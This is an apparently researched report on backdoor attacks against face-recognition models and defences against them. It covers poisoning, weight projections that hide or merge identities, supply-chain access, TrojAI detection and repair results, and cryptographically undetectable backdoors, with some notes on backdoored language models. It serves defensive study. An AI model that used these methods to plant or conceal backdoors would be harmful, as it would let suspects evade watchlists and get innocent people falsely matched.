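Real glasses were less reliable than digitally added ones. Five volunteers each wore two pairs and posed at five angles. With sunglasses and 40 poisoned images, the attack worked in every photograph of two volunteers, but it never became fully reliable for the other three, even with 200 poisoned images. The attack worked less well with the reading glasses. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger study, with seven objects as triggers and 3,205 images of ten volunteers. It found that physical triggers could be highly successful if the attacker allowed carefully for the limits of real objects. More recent attacks use subtler triggers, such as the light make-up described in *From Detection to Correction* (2025).

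### Why so little poison is enough

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation for a very small model. Let π be the share of one class's training examples that the attacker poisons, and let α be the strength of the trigger, or how far it shifts an image from the original. An attacker wants both to be small, because poisoned examples are easier to find when π is large and the trigger is easier to see when α is large.

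If a model's internal features stay fixed during training, poisoned examples shift its weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα, where π is the fraction of training examples poisoned and α is the trigger's strength. Adding the trigger to a new image moves the image a distance α in the same direction, so the total effect is proportional to πα². An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong to get the same effect.

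Modern networks change their internal features as they learn. In Seddik and Seddik's model, this lets training build a detector for the trigger itself. The effect grows with πα⁴, where π is the fraction of training examples poisoned and α is the trigger's strength. Poisoning a hundredth as many examples therefore requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong (the fourth root of 100) for the same effect. When π is small, the change in accuracy on ordinary images is proportional to π², so poisoning a tenth as many examples makes that change about a hundred times smaller.

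In experiments on digits, clothing and small colour photographs, the researchers confirmed that a weaker trigger is enough to attack networks that learn features, at every level of poisoning. They did not test faces, but the theory suggests that an audit based on simpler models would overestimate how much poison an attacker needs.

A larger training set may not offer much protection either. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly the same, so the share needed fell as the training set grew. It is an open question whether this holds for face recognition, because a face model learns from labelled photographs of separate people, not from running text.

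### Backdoors in face matching

The 2017 face experiments used a fixed list of people, but a watchlist system has to compare faces that were not in its training data. *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* (Voth, Dane and colleagues, 2025) reports that backdoor attacks designed for fixed lists perform poorly in this setting. In supplementary results (Voth, 2025), models trained with these attacks made so many errors on ordinary faces that probably nobody would use them. Voth and colleagues got better results by changing the formula that training minimises, which requires control of the training process.

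Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, showed that poisoned training data alone can be enough to compromise a face-recognition model. They added a trigger to images of many people's faces and labeled them all as one person. The model learned to place any face with the trigger in one region of the embedding space. Two different people with the trigger then matched each other in up to 100% of comparisons, while accuracy on ordinary faces hardly changed. The attack worked on all five network designs they tested.

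This kind of backdoor needs an insider to enrol in the system while wearing the trigger. Anyone else who wears it can then pass as the insider. The team also tried to make the trigger match people who had enrolled normally, which would remove the need for an insider, but the success rate never exceeded 15.2%.

The main tests poisoned 5% of the training images, about 500 times the share in Chen and colleagues' glasses experiment. In a training set of several million photographs, 5% would be hundreds of thousands of images. A contractor who trains the model could add that many, but someone who contributes a few pictures to a public collection could not.

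An accomplice has no obvious way to enrol in a watchlist, since the agency chooses whose faces go on it. The backdoor might still help a listed person avoid a match. If the trigger moves every wearer's embedding to the same region, it should also move a suspect's embedding away from that of their reference photograph. This is an inference, because Le Roux and colleagues tested impersonation, not evasion.

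### One corrupted model among several

Some systems run a liveness check, or antispoofer, between the face detector and the recognition network to decide whether the camera is seeing a real person or a photograph or mask. Le Roux's team tested 20 combinations of these three models and found that a backdoor in any one of them could compromise the whole system.

For an impersonation to succeed, the face has to get through each stage. The team therefore calculated the overall success rate as

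share of faces detected × share that pass the liveness check × share that falsely match

A backdoor that almost always fools the recognition network can still fail often because the liveness check rejects the face. In one combination that the researchers describe in detail, the liveness check rejected about 80% of faces with a small, patch-like trigger, which limited the overall success rate to about 20%. A fainter pattern spread over the whole face got through more often, and the best overall success rate for a backdoored recognition network in that combination was 71.3%. A street camera that searches a watchlist may have no liveness check to block such attacks.

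Attacking the earlier stages could work better. With a backdoor in the liveness check, up to 100% of fake faces with the trigger passed as live when the check was tested alone, and the best overall impersonation rate was 82.5%. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes another poisoning attack that lets chosen fakes through this stage.

The highest overall rate, 93.4%, came from a backdoor in the face detector. When the trigger was present, the detector put the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places, so the alignment software distorted the face. The recognition network hadn't been trained on such faces, and it often matched distorted faces of different people to each other. An agency that checked only its recognition network would miss the backdoor. The researchers added the triggers to image files, so the results don't show how well a worn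 object would work.

### Hiding one person by changing the weights

An attacker who has the finished model does not need training data or a trigger. Irad Zehavi, Roee Nitzan and Adi Shamir of the Weizmann Institute showed in *Facial Misrecognition Systems* that a simple change to a recognition network's last layer can make it fail to recognize one chosen person. Even when that person's face is uncovered, the system will usually fail to match a new camera image to any older photograph of them.

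The attack relies on the way embeddings cluster. Let c be the average direction of one person's embeddings. Each of that person's photographs has an embedding v, which has one part along c and another at right angles to it. If every embedding has length 1, a typical one might be

v = 0.84c + 0.54r

where r is a direction of length 1 that varies from photograph to photograph with things such as pose and light. The numbers are assumptions for illustration. If r for one photograph is unrelated to r for another, the similarity between the two photographs is 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.7. All of that similarity comes from the part along c.

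The attack removes the part along c from every embedding, an operation called a projection. This leaves only 0.54r for each of the target's photographs. Because cosine similarity compares only directions, the similarity between two of these photographs falls from about 0.7 to about 0. This is below the threshold, so the system treats them as photographs of different people.

A globe illustrates this in three dimensions. If the globe is flattened onto the plane of its equator, a tight cluster of points around the north pole lands close to the centre but on different sides of it, so the points now lie in every direction from the centre. A cluster near the equator hardly moves.

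Other people's embeddings are like the cluster near the equator, because the embeddings of unrelated faces are roughly at right angles to each other. FaceNet, the model in these experiments, produces embeddings of 512 numbers, so a stranger's embedding typically has a component of only about 1/√512, or 0.044, along c. Removing that component would change the similarity between two photographs of the stranger from 0.7 to about 0.699.

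A projection is a linear operation, so it only multiplies and adds the numbers in an embedding. The last layer of a recognition network is usually linear too, so its weights can be changed to include the projection without altering the model's size or structure. Developers often retrain only the last layer when they adapt a public model to a new task, so an attacker could publish the altered copy as an improved version.

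### Merging two people

The same method can make the system match two different people. Let c₁ and c₂ be the average directions of their embeddings. The attacker removes the direction c₁ − c₂, the line between the two clusters. On the globe, this is like turning one cluster directly above the other and then flattening the globe so that both land in the same place.

With the numbers assumed above, the similarity between a photograph of one person and a photograph of the other would rise from about 0 to about 0.55. The similarity between two photographs of the same person would fall from 0.7 to about 0.55, because flattening shortens the part they share but not their differences. Also stretching the space along the direction of the merged cluster can bring merged photographs closer together, but a stronger stretch reduces accuracy on other people more.

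Merging has different uses from hiding. Someone merged with another person could travel on that person's genuine passport without a morph or a disguise. A criminal could also make a street-camera system report a sighting somewhere else, if the other person was there at the time. An innocent person merged with a suspect would be falsely matched at every camera that uses the altered model, much as if their photograph had been filed under the suspect's name.

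### How well the weight changes worked

Zehavi's team tried to hide ten celebrities, one at a time, with 100 attacks on each. The altered model failed to match different photographs of the same celebrity in 97.02% to 98.31% of comparisons. The unaltered model was right about 99.35% of the pairs in a standard test using photographs of other people. For seven of the ten celebrities, the attack lowered that figure by less than 0.05 percentage points or not at all, and the largest drop was 0.10 points. The test has 6,000 pairs, so a drop of 0.05 points means about three more mistakes.

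The team also merged the identities of four pairs of celebrities who look very different from each other. Photographs of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson matched in 98.47% of comparisons, and the rates for the other three pairs were above 98%.

One model can contain several backdoors. When the team hid all ten celebrities in the same copy, the failure rate for each was still at least 96.39%, and accuracy on other people fell by 0.48 points. Different attackers could add backdoors without knowing about each other, because each can treat the already altered model as if it were clean.

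The match threshold affects hiding and merging in opposite ways. The researchers set one threshold using ordinary pairs of strangers and a stricter one using strangers who look alike. The table gives average success rates for randomly chosen people on the more accurate of the team's two versions of FaceNet.

| Threshold chosen with | Hiding one person | Merging two people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strangers | 97.4% | 94.8% |
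| Strangers who look alike | 99.5% | 77.5% |

A strict threshold therefore makes it harder to make the system match two different people, but easier to hide someone from it. Watchlist systems tend to use strict thresholds to limit false alerts, and these would give little protection against a model altered to hide a suspect.

The attack sometimes fails, and video again gives the system more chances to recognize the suspect. If 2.5% of comparisons still match the suspect, ten independent frames would produce at least one match about 22% of the time. That figure would be lower if the frames were similar and higher if the system had several reference photographs of the suspect.

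All the experiments used FaceNet and pictures of well-known people. The geometry should apply to other networks that compare embeddings by angle and end with a linear layer, but the team did not test commercial products. Common detection methods look for a trigger, which this backdoor does not have. Accuracy tests would reveal the backdoor only if they compared different photographs of the hidden person.

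### Earlier attacks on weights

Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, had already used trial and error to make a network confuse one person with another. Their program changed a random selection of weights, tested the result on thousands of images and kept the changes that made the impostor match the target more often without much effect on anybody else. It repeated this 300 to 400 times for each pair of people, and a couple of hundred repetitions took 12 to 18 hours.

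They tried 150 pairs of impostors and targets. In 15% of them, the altered network accepted the impostor as the target at least 40% of the time, while its accuracy on other images stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original. For a few pairs, the acceptance rate reached 75%. The method used much more computing time than the projection, worked less often and reduced general accuracy more. It also needed pictures of other people to check for side effects, whereas Zehavi's team needed only pictures of the people they were targeting.

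Dumford and Scheirer assumed that the attacker breaks into a system already in use and changes its model file. An agency could detect the change by comparing the file's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with that of a known good copy. This check fails if the publisher altered the model before the agency received it, because the agency's reference copy would also contain the backdoor.

Attackers can also change weights without editing the file. A computer stores each weight as a row of ones and zeros, called bits, and a hardware fault can flip a bit while the model is in memory. Flipping a single bit in some positions changes the weight enormously. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* cites two studies that looked for small sets of bit flips that would produce a chosen error. Neither study attacked watchlist face matching, so their relevance here is an inference. An attacker would also need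 a way to cause faults at precise places in the agency's hardware.

### Who could plant a backdoor

To corrupt a model, an attacker has to reach it somewhere between the collection of its training images and its daily use. Gu and colleagues call this route the model supply chain, by analogy with physical products. Attackers at different points along it need very different kinds of access.

| Who | Access needed | Evidence from experiments |
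|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Can add labelled images, but cannot see the model | 57 images gave about 90% success on a fixed list of people (Chen and colleagues) |
| Model publisher | Has a copy of the model and can offer an altered one for download | One person failed to match in about 97% to 98% of comparisons (*Facial Misrecognition Systems*) |
| Training contractor | Controls the data and the training | Strangers wearing the same trigger matched in up to 100% of comparisons (Le Roux and colleagues) |
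| Insider | Can reach the data or the model file, or enrol while wearing a trigger | Any of the three results above, depending on the person's job |
| Intruder | Breaks into the computer that holds the model | 15% of impostor and target pairs reached at least 40% false matches (Dumford and Scheirer) |

The data supplier needs the least access but has the least control. *Wicked Oddities*, presented at a 2025 conference, examines a supplier who provides pictures of only one person, labels them correctly and knows nothing about the model or the other people in the training set. The attack worked better when the supplier carefully chose which pictures to poison. This scenario seems quite realistic, because a developer who buys or collects photographs from many places can't easily check each source.

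*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) argues, by contrast, that attacks through training data are far from feasible, because outsiders usually don't know the system they want to attack. Chen and colleagues' attacker did not need to know the system, but they assumed that the poisoned images would enter the training set. An outsider would have to find out which image collections a vendor uses, get pictures into them and wait for the next version of the model. That seems difficult for a small armed group but much easier for a state with agents inside a supplier.

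An attacker who publishes an altered model needs less luck, but a developer still has to choose it. Developers download free recognition models because training a good one is expensive, and Gu and colleagues found that developers often obtained models in ways that would let an attacker substitute a backdoored copy. Large vendors that train their own recognition networks are less exposed, though they might still download a face detector. A small agency building a tool to sort seized photographs might use a popular model from the internet.

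A contractor or an insider at a vendor has the best opportunity to alter the model, because they can control both the data and the weights. The customer may receive only the finished model and have no way to examine how the vendor made it. A backdoor in a large vendor's model could affect many agencies at once.

An insider at the agency could alter the installed model, but deleting a suspect's watchlist entry or replacing the photograph may be easier. Altering the model leaves the watchlist looking complete, and the change still works if a colleague adds a new photograph of the suspect. The insider would need to repeat the change whenever the agency installed a new version of the model.

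None of these studies reports a backdoor in a recognition system that police, border or intelligence agencies were using. Kristopher Reese, IARPA's programme manager for research on trojans, calls them "an increasingly realistic threat" and says researchers have found them relatively easy to plant, but IARPA's article does not cite a real case either. Real cases could also go unnoticed, because a model altered to hide one suspect would make errors that look like ordinary misses.

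## Finding and removing hidden faults in a model

An agency that receives only a finished model can look for a backdoor by searching the weights for statistical traces or by searching for an image pattern that triggers it. IARPA tested both methods in TrojAI, a research programme that began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that each method worked well on some kinds of model, but that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be sure it is gone.

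### How TrojAI tested detectors

NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors, and grouped them into rounds by task. In each round they published some labelled models, which research teams used to develop detectors. They kept a test set secret on NIST's computers. They usually kept a second set secret too, to check whether teams had tuned their software to the first through repeated submissions. Teams sent in finished programs, which NIST ran without an internet connection or human help, so nobody could work out the triggers by studying the hidden models' mistakes.

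The first rounds came with about 1,000 labelled models. Later rounds came with far fewer, in some cases only one clean model and one with a backdoor, to imitate the situation of a buyer who has few other models to compare a new one with.

The image-classification models sorted computer-made pictures of traffic signs in street scenes. The trigger was a coloured polygon or a filter that tinted the whole picture. Some polygons worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour. The test team also added triggers to signs where they were meant to have no effect and labelled those pictures correctly, so that each model had to learn exactly when a trigger applied. In the object-detection rounds, a trigger could make a model miss an object, which could help someone hide a vehicle from a drone. None of the rounds tested face matching.

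Each detector scored every model from 0 to 1 for how likely the model was to contain a backdoor. TrojAI first graded the scores by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Teams then spent a lot of time making their scores less extreme, which did nothing to separate backdoored models from clean ones. The programme switched to ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of backdoored models the detector flags against the share of clean models it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off score.

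The area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose a detector gives three backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean models scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The backdoored model scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

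### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in a model's weights, without running the model on any images. A program reduces each layer's weights to summary numbers, such as their largest value, average and spread. It may add singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. A classifier then learns, from models labelled as clean or backdoored, which combinations of these numbers suggest a backdoor. Once trained, it can usually check a new model quickly.

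A method from the University of California, San Diego, can detect a backdoor from the weights in a classifier's last layer, which has one row for each class. If the backdoor's trigger has to make the classifier assign pictures from every other class to one target class, the target class must accept a much wider range of features than the rest, and its row accumulates unusually large positive weights. The method adds up each row and checks for an outlier. If nine of the sums run from 1 to 2 and the tenth is 5, the gap below the tenth is three quarters of the full range of the sums. Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample, would flag that row.

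Comparing individual weights is harder because neurons have no fixed order. Swapping two neurons and their connections moves many weights but leaves the model's output unchanged. One TrojAI team therefore sorted the weights in each layer by size before comparing models. In a separate 2022 competition, where training started from random weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for models that classify handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for models that classify traffic signs.

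Sorting made detection worse for TrojAI models that the testers had adapted from a shared public model. For one architecture, the ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.80, probably because the neurons were already in the same order and sorting discarded useful information about position. A detector can instead subtract the public original from an adapted model and examine only what has changed.

Large models are harder to check. Many small changes to the weights can add up to a strong backdoor while each looks like ordinary variation. In a TrojAI comparison that used the same dataset and trigger type, detection became less accurate as the models grew. An attacker who knows which statistics a detector uses can also adjust the weights so that they look normal. Even a correct warning gives only a probability, not a trigger that an investigator could show to the vendor.

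The need for labelled examples of clean and backdoored networks is a serious problem for face recognition, because a vendor's network may be the only one of its design that an agency ever sees.

### Recovering the trigger

Trigger inversion uses the model's outputs to reconstruct a pattern that could be the trigger. It needs a copy of the model and some clean images, but no example of the trigger. Neural Cleanse, an early and influential version, assumes that a backdoor reduces the change needed to produce its target label. Making a model without a backdoor label every picture "boat" should take a large change to each picture, but a small pattern is enough if the model has a "boat" backdoor.

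For each class t, the program looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m. In the notation of *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense* (2022), pasting the pattern onto a clean image xᵢ gives

xᵢ′ = (1 − m) ⊙ xᵢ + m ⊙ Δ

The mask is 1 at every pixel that the pattern covers and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The program then solves

minimise Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ′), t) + λ‖m‖₁

Here f is the model, and the loss L is small when the model outputs t. The term ‖m‖₁ sums the mask's values to count the covered pixels, and λ sets how strongly the search penalises a large pattern. The program looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign nearly all the images to class t. In practice the mask can take values between 0 and 1, so that the program can use gradients, as an attacker does when designing a patch.

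*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains how Neural Cleanse detects a backdoor. The program repeats the search for every class and checks whether one pattern is much smaller than the others. It compares each pattern's distance from the median size with the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from that median. If the median pattern covers 100 pixels, the typical distance is 10 pixels, and the pattern for "boat" covers 30 pixels, the anomaly index for "boat" is (100 − 30) / (1.4826 × 10), or about 4.7. The constant 1.4826 makes the typical distance comparable to a standard deviation, and Neural Cleanse treats any index above 2 as suspicious.

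Searching every class takes a long time. If a trigger affects only one type of object, a scanner may have to try every pair of source and target classes, which means 14,280 pairs for 120 classes. In one TrojAI object-detection round, existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per model, but the limit was ten minutes. ODSCAN, a program from Purdue University and its partners, took a few hundred seconds because it quickly dropped the less promising classes and parts of the image.

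*Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that Neural Cleanse's search can also settle on a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was designed to find. The method assumes that the trigger is small and looks much the same each time. A filter that tints the whole picture covers every pixel, so a search for the smallest mask is unsuited to it. Later programs search for changes to the whole image, or for unusual patterns in the model's internal features.

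Attackers can prepare for inversion too. TrojAI researchers designed an attack called GRASP that changes how the model's output varies around the trigger, so that gradients no longer lead the search to the trigger, which still works.

Inversion can be extended to vision-language models. In one test, the backdoors activated only when the picture contained a certain patch and the question contained certain trigger text. Searching for both at once raised the ROC-AUC from 0.6 to 0.92.

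### Scores in the image rounds

The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each method. They give no weight-analysis scores for the first four rounds.

| Round | Task | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classification | 0.91 | – |
| August 2020 | Classification | 0.91 | – |
| December 2020 | Classification | 0.92 | – |
| February 2021 | Classification | 0.93 | – |
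| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classification | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 | 0.75 |

Weight analysis did very well in 2022 and badly in 2023. The August 2022 round used only two network designs and one dataset, so a classifier could learn what clean weights looked like. The February 2023 round mixed several designs and datasets. The weight-analysis program that scored 0.99 in September 2022 scored no more than 0.56 in February 2023, which is close to guessing. Trigger inversion was more consistent because it tests a model's behavior and depends less on whether the model resembles earlier ones.

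Detectors often did poorly on models from other rounds, even when the task was the same. NIST ran detectors from three early classification rounds on one another's models. One team's detector did well on the December 2020 models it was built for, but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Purdue's detectors became more general with each round.

Combining detectors from different teams improved the results. On the December 2020 models, a combination of 17 detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.148, compared with 0.233 for the best combination from a single team. Lower is better, and a detector that always answered 0.5 would score 0.69. Five well-chosen detectors did almost as well as all 17.

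The test team also examined which kinds of model detectors misjudged, counting only detectors that had reached a minimum score. In September 2022, these detectors correctly judged 87% of models with more than 15 classes, but only 76% of those with fewer. They found whole-image filter triggers more easily than small polygon triggers, although filters break the assumption behind Neural Cleanse. In August 2022, they correctly judged 67% of the object-detection models with a trigger that changed an object's label, and 89% of the others.

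These scores come from tests in which half the models had backdoors. A detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.93 might catch 85% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 15% of clean ones. In the TrojAI tests, 85% of its warnings would be correct. If only one model in 100 on the market had a backdoor, about 5% of its warnings would be correct. A model that passed would have about a 0.2% chance of having a backdoor, down from 1%. An agency could therefore use a warning as a reason to investigate, but hardly as grounds for accusing a vendor.

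### Shortcuts in models that nobody attacked

Some warnings point to a real weakness that nobody planted. For example, a model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans because an adversary who discovers one can use it much like a planted trigger.

Trigger inversion finds these shortcuts because it searches for any small pattern that reliably changes the model's answer. *Pick your Poison* reports that Neural Cleanse produced a near-perfect trigger for the class "airplane", which nobody had poisoned, and that the trigger looked like an aeroplane.

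False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. To reduce them, the test team trained accurate models that were hard to mislead with adversarial examples, so that planted backdoors would stand out. This probably made backdoors easier to detect than in ordinary commercial models, whose developers may not have taken the same care.

How often a recovered pattern changes a model's answers is not enough to tell whether someone planted it. ODSCAN reports that patches could change the answers of clean object detectors more than 50% of the time, while attempts to recover planted triggers often produced imperfect copies that worked only 50% to 70% of the time. The method therefore also compares how confident the model is in its wrong answers.

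Ex-Ray, another program from the Purdue group, checks whether a recovered trigger merely imitates the normal difference between two classes. It first uses clean pictures of both classes to find the smallest set of neurons whose activity distinguishes them. Swapping the activity of those neurons between the classes makes the model mistake each class for the other. The program then finds the neurons that account for the trigger's effect. If the two sets largely overlap, it treats the trigger as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%, and that of another scanner by 17% to 41%.

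A filter that separates planted backdoors from natural ones could be dangerous if an agency used it to dismiss warnings. An attacker might choose a trigger that resembles a normal feature of the target class, and the filter might then classify the planted backdoor as natural. Whether a backdoor was planted matters to someone investigating sabotage, but an agency deciding whether to use the model needs to know about both kinds.

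### Removing a backdoor

Throwing away a suspect model can be expensive, so TrojAI also tested ways to repair one. The most direct is fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on clean, correctly labelled pictures. This may leave the backdoor largely intact, because training on pictures without the trigger does little to change the model's response to it. The traffic-sign backdoor that Gu and colleagues planted in 2017 partly survived retraining on another country's signs.

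A defender who has recovered the trigger can fine-tune the model to ignore it by training it on clean pictures with the trigger added and the correct labels kept. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) warns that this works much less well when the recovered trigger differs from the real one, as it often does.

Pruning removes neurons that seem to serve the backdoor. Neurons that respond to a trigger often stay inactive on ordinary images, so a defender can delete the inactive ones and then fine-tune the model to repair any damage. But some inactive neurons may be needed for rare, legitimate images.

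In distillation, a new or partly retrained model (the student) learns to imitate the suspect model (the teacher) on clean pictures. The student should learn the useful behaviour without being exposed to the trigger. One version that Reese and colleagues describe needs only 5% of the clean training data. Another method, SEAM, trains the model on random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correctly labelled pictures.

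TrojAI measured repairs by a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × C₁ / C₀

A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the corresponding accuracies on ordinary images. If a repair cuts the attack's success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 95% to 90%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.947, or about 0.76.

In the 2024 image round, simple pruning had a fidelity of 0.52. The triggers still worked 24% of the time, and models that had never had a backdoor were only 51% accurate afterward. The best method the SRI team describes cut the attack's success to 7% and kept accuracy at 96% or more, with a fidelity of 0.94 or 0.97 (the final report gives both figures).

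That method leaves the backdoor in place and adds a second network, which compares the model's internal activity on each new image with its activity on 300 reference images and corrects whatever looks wrong. The second network learned from 288 traffic-sign models, half of which had known backdoors. In a related test, triggers worked 29% of the time when the reference images came from a different source, compared with 18% with the usual reference images.

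The testers could measure these results because they had planted the triggers. An agency that doesn't know the trigger couldn't check whether a repair had worked. Further training can also make a backdoor harder to find. In a study of language models that the TrojAI team cites, training against bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The team concludes that complete removal is an unsolved problem.

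### A backdoor tied to one person's face

The face-recognition network that Zehavi's team altered to hide one person has no patch for trigger inversion to recover and no list of classes for it to search. An auditor could use a face generator to look for a face whose photographs fail to match each other, but would have to find that one face among all possible faces.

Weight analysis might do better against the simplest form of the attack. The altered last layer can no longer produce output along one direction, so one of its singular values falls to zero. A program that computes singular values, as several TrojAI detectors did, could detect this. However, an attacker could evade the check by leaving a weak, meaningless signal along that direction, and some unaltered networks may also have singular values close to zero. TrojAI did not test this attack, so this assessment is an inference from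 the attack's geometry.

An agency could also test for the effect directly by comparing the photographs it holds of each person on its watchlist. Five photographs of one person make ten pairs. At the 5% miss rate assumed in the border example, an unaltered model would fail to match about one pair in every two such sets. A model altered to hide that person would fail to match nearly all ten. The same exercise could reveal whether somebody had altered the model to treat two listed people as one. It would not work for a person with only one photograph, or for somebody not yet on the watchlist.

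This kind of backdoor may also be easier to remove than most, because it damages only the last layer. One TrojAI repair method replaces a classifier's last layer with fixed new weights and retrains the rest of the model on clean images. A version for face matching would probably restore the missing direction, but the agency would need suitable training photographs and have to recompute every embedding in its gallery.

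### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect in practice, however good detectors become. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved this for two situations, under cryptographic assumptions like those that online banking relies on.

In the black-box case, the defender can only submit inputs to the model and read its answers. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If an image contains a valid signature in its faint pixel details, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. To find even one such image by querying the model, the defender would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes that nobody can do this in a feasible amount of time. Someone who examined the network's structure might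 still notice the added check.

The white-box case is more troubling because the defender has the model's weights and still can't detect the fault. Training normally starts from random numbers. The attacker replaces these with numbers that look random but contain a secret structure, which later lets the attacker change the model's answers. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the finished model from an honestly trained one, even if the defender also has the training data and the starting numbers. This assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

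The white-box proof covers simple networks built on a layer of random features, not the deep networks that agencies use for face recognition. It also assumes that the attacker controls the training, as a contractor might. An agency could block this particular method by choosing the random numbers itself and repeating the training to check that it gets the same model. It would need the training data to do this, and a vendor that treats the data as a trade secret would probably refuse to share it.

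An attacker who can only supply poisoned data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose secret rule reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples. The backdoor works only if the model learns the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, so an attacker cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

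Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the rule was learnable, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. Both stayed at chance level when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The argument doesn't contradict the 2022 proof, because in that proof the secret enters through the random numbers instead of the labels. It assumes that the defender already has examples labelled by whether they set off the backdoor. An agency would probably get those only by testing the model aggressively or by investigating an attack. Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the rule, so it doesn't guarantee that a defender could detect the backdoor.

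An agency might be able to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and others as evidence that repairing models could avoid some of the difficulties of perfect detection. The agency could then treat every purchased model as suspect and repair it before use. Repair would make clean models somewhat less accurate, and with current methods the agency still could not confirm that a hidden backdoor was gone.

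## Defences against manipulated images

An agency can train its model to resist altered images, clean or screen images before recognition, or check that a live face was in front of a trusted camera. Each defence works against only some attacks, and researchers have tested most of them far more thoroughly on photographs of objects than on faces. None of them removes a backdoor from the model.

### Training on altered images

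In adversarial training, the training program repeatedly attacks the model it is building, usually with projected gradient descent, and adjusts the weights so that the model labels the altered images correctly. Mądry's team wrote this in 2017 as a min-max problem:

min_θ E [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no element of δ larger than ε

The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the change δ that makes the loss L as large as possible for an image x with the correct label y. The outer minimum represents the defender, who chooses weights θ that keep this worst-case loss low on average (E) over the training images. Training with ten attack steps per image needs about eleven times as many gradient calculations as usual.

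Adversarial training makes a model more resistant partly by making it rely less on faint patterns. Suppose a strong pattern adds 2.0 to the score for the right answer, through weights whose sizes total 20, and thousands of faint patterns add another 0.5, through weights whose sizes total 100. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.01 can take at most 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 from the strong pattern's contribution, but 0.01 × 100 = 1.0 from the faint patterns'. Under attack, the faint patterns can therefore lower the score more than they raise it, so adversarial training reduces their weights. On ordinary images, the model then loses the 0.5 they added and gets some difficult pictures wrong.

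RobustBench is a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. It tests its entries with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a model's score if someone finds a stronger attack. The table shows results from its April 2026 listing. The ImageNet figures, for photographs in 1,000 classes, come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

| Test and model | Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
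|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 8 | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry's team | 8 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 8 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, most robust | 8 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, most robust | 4 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, but an attacker can still make it fail on about a fifth of the pictures it would otherwise get right. Results are much worse for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024.

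The measured loss of ordinary accuracy depends on which models are compared. The best defended CIFAR-10 model is 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the undefended model in the table, but 5.8 points less accurate than the best undefended model that Bunzel found. On ImageNet, the most robust model is 12.2 points less accurate than the best undefended one. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared 30 defended ImageNet models with undefended models of the same design, the defended models were 8.5 points less accurate on average.

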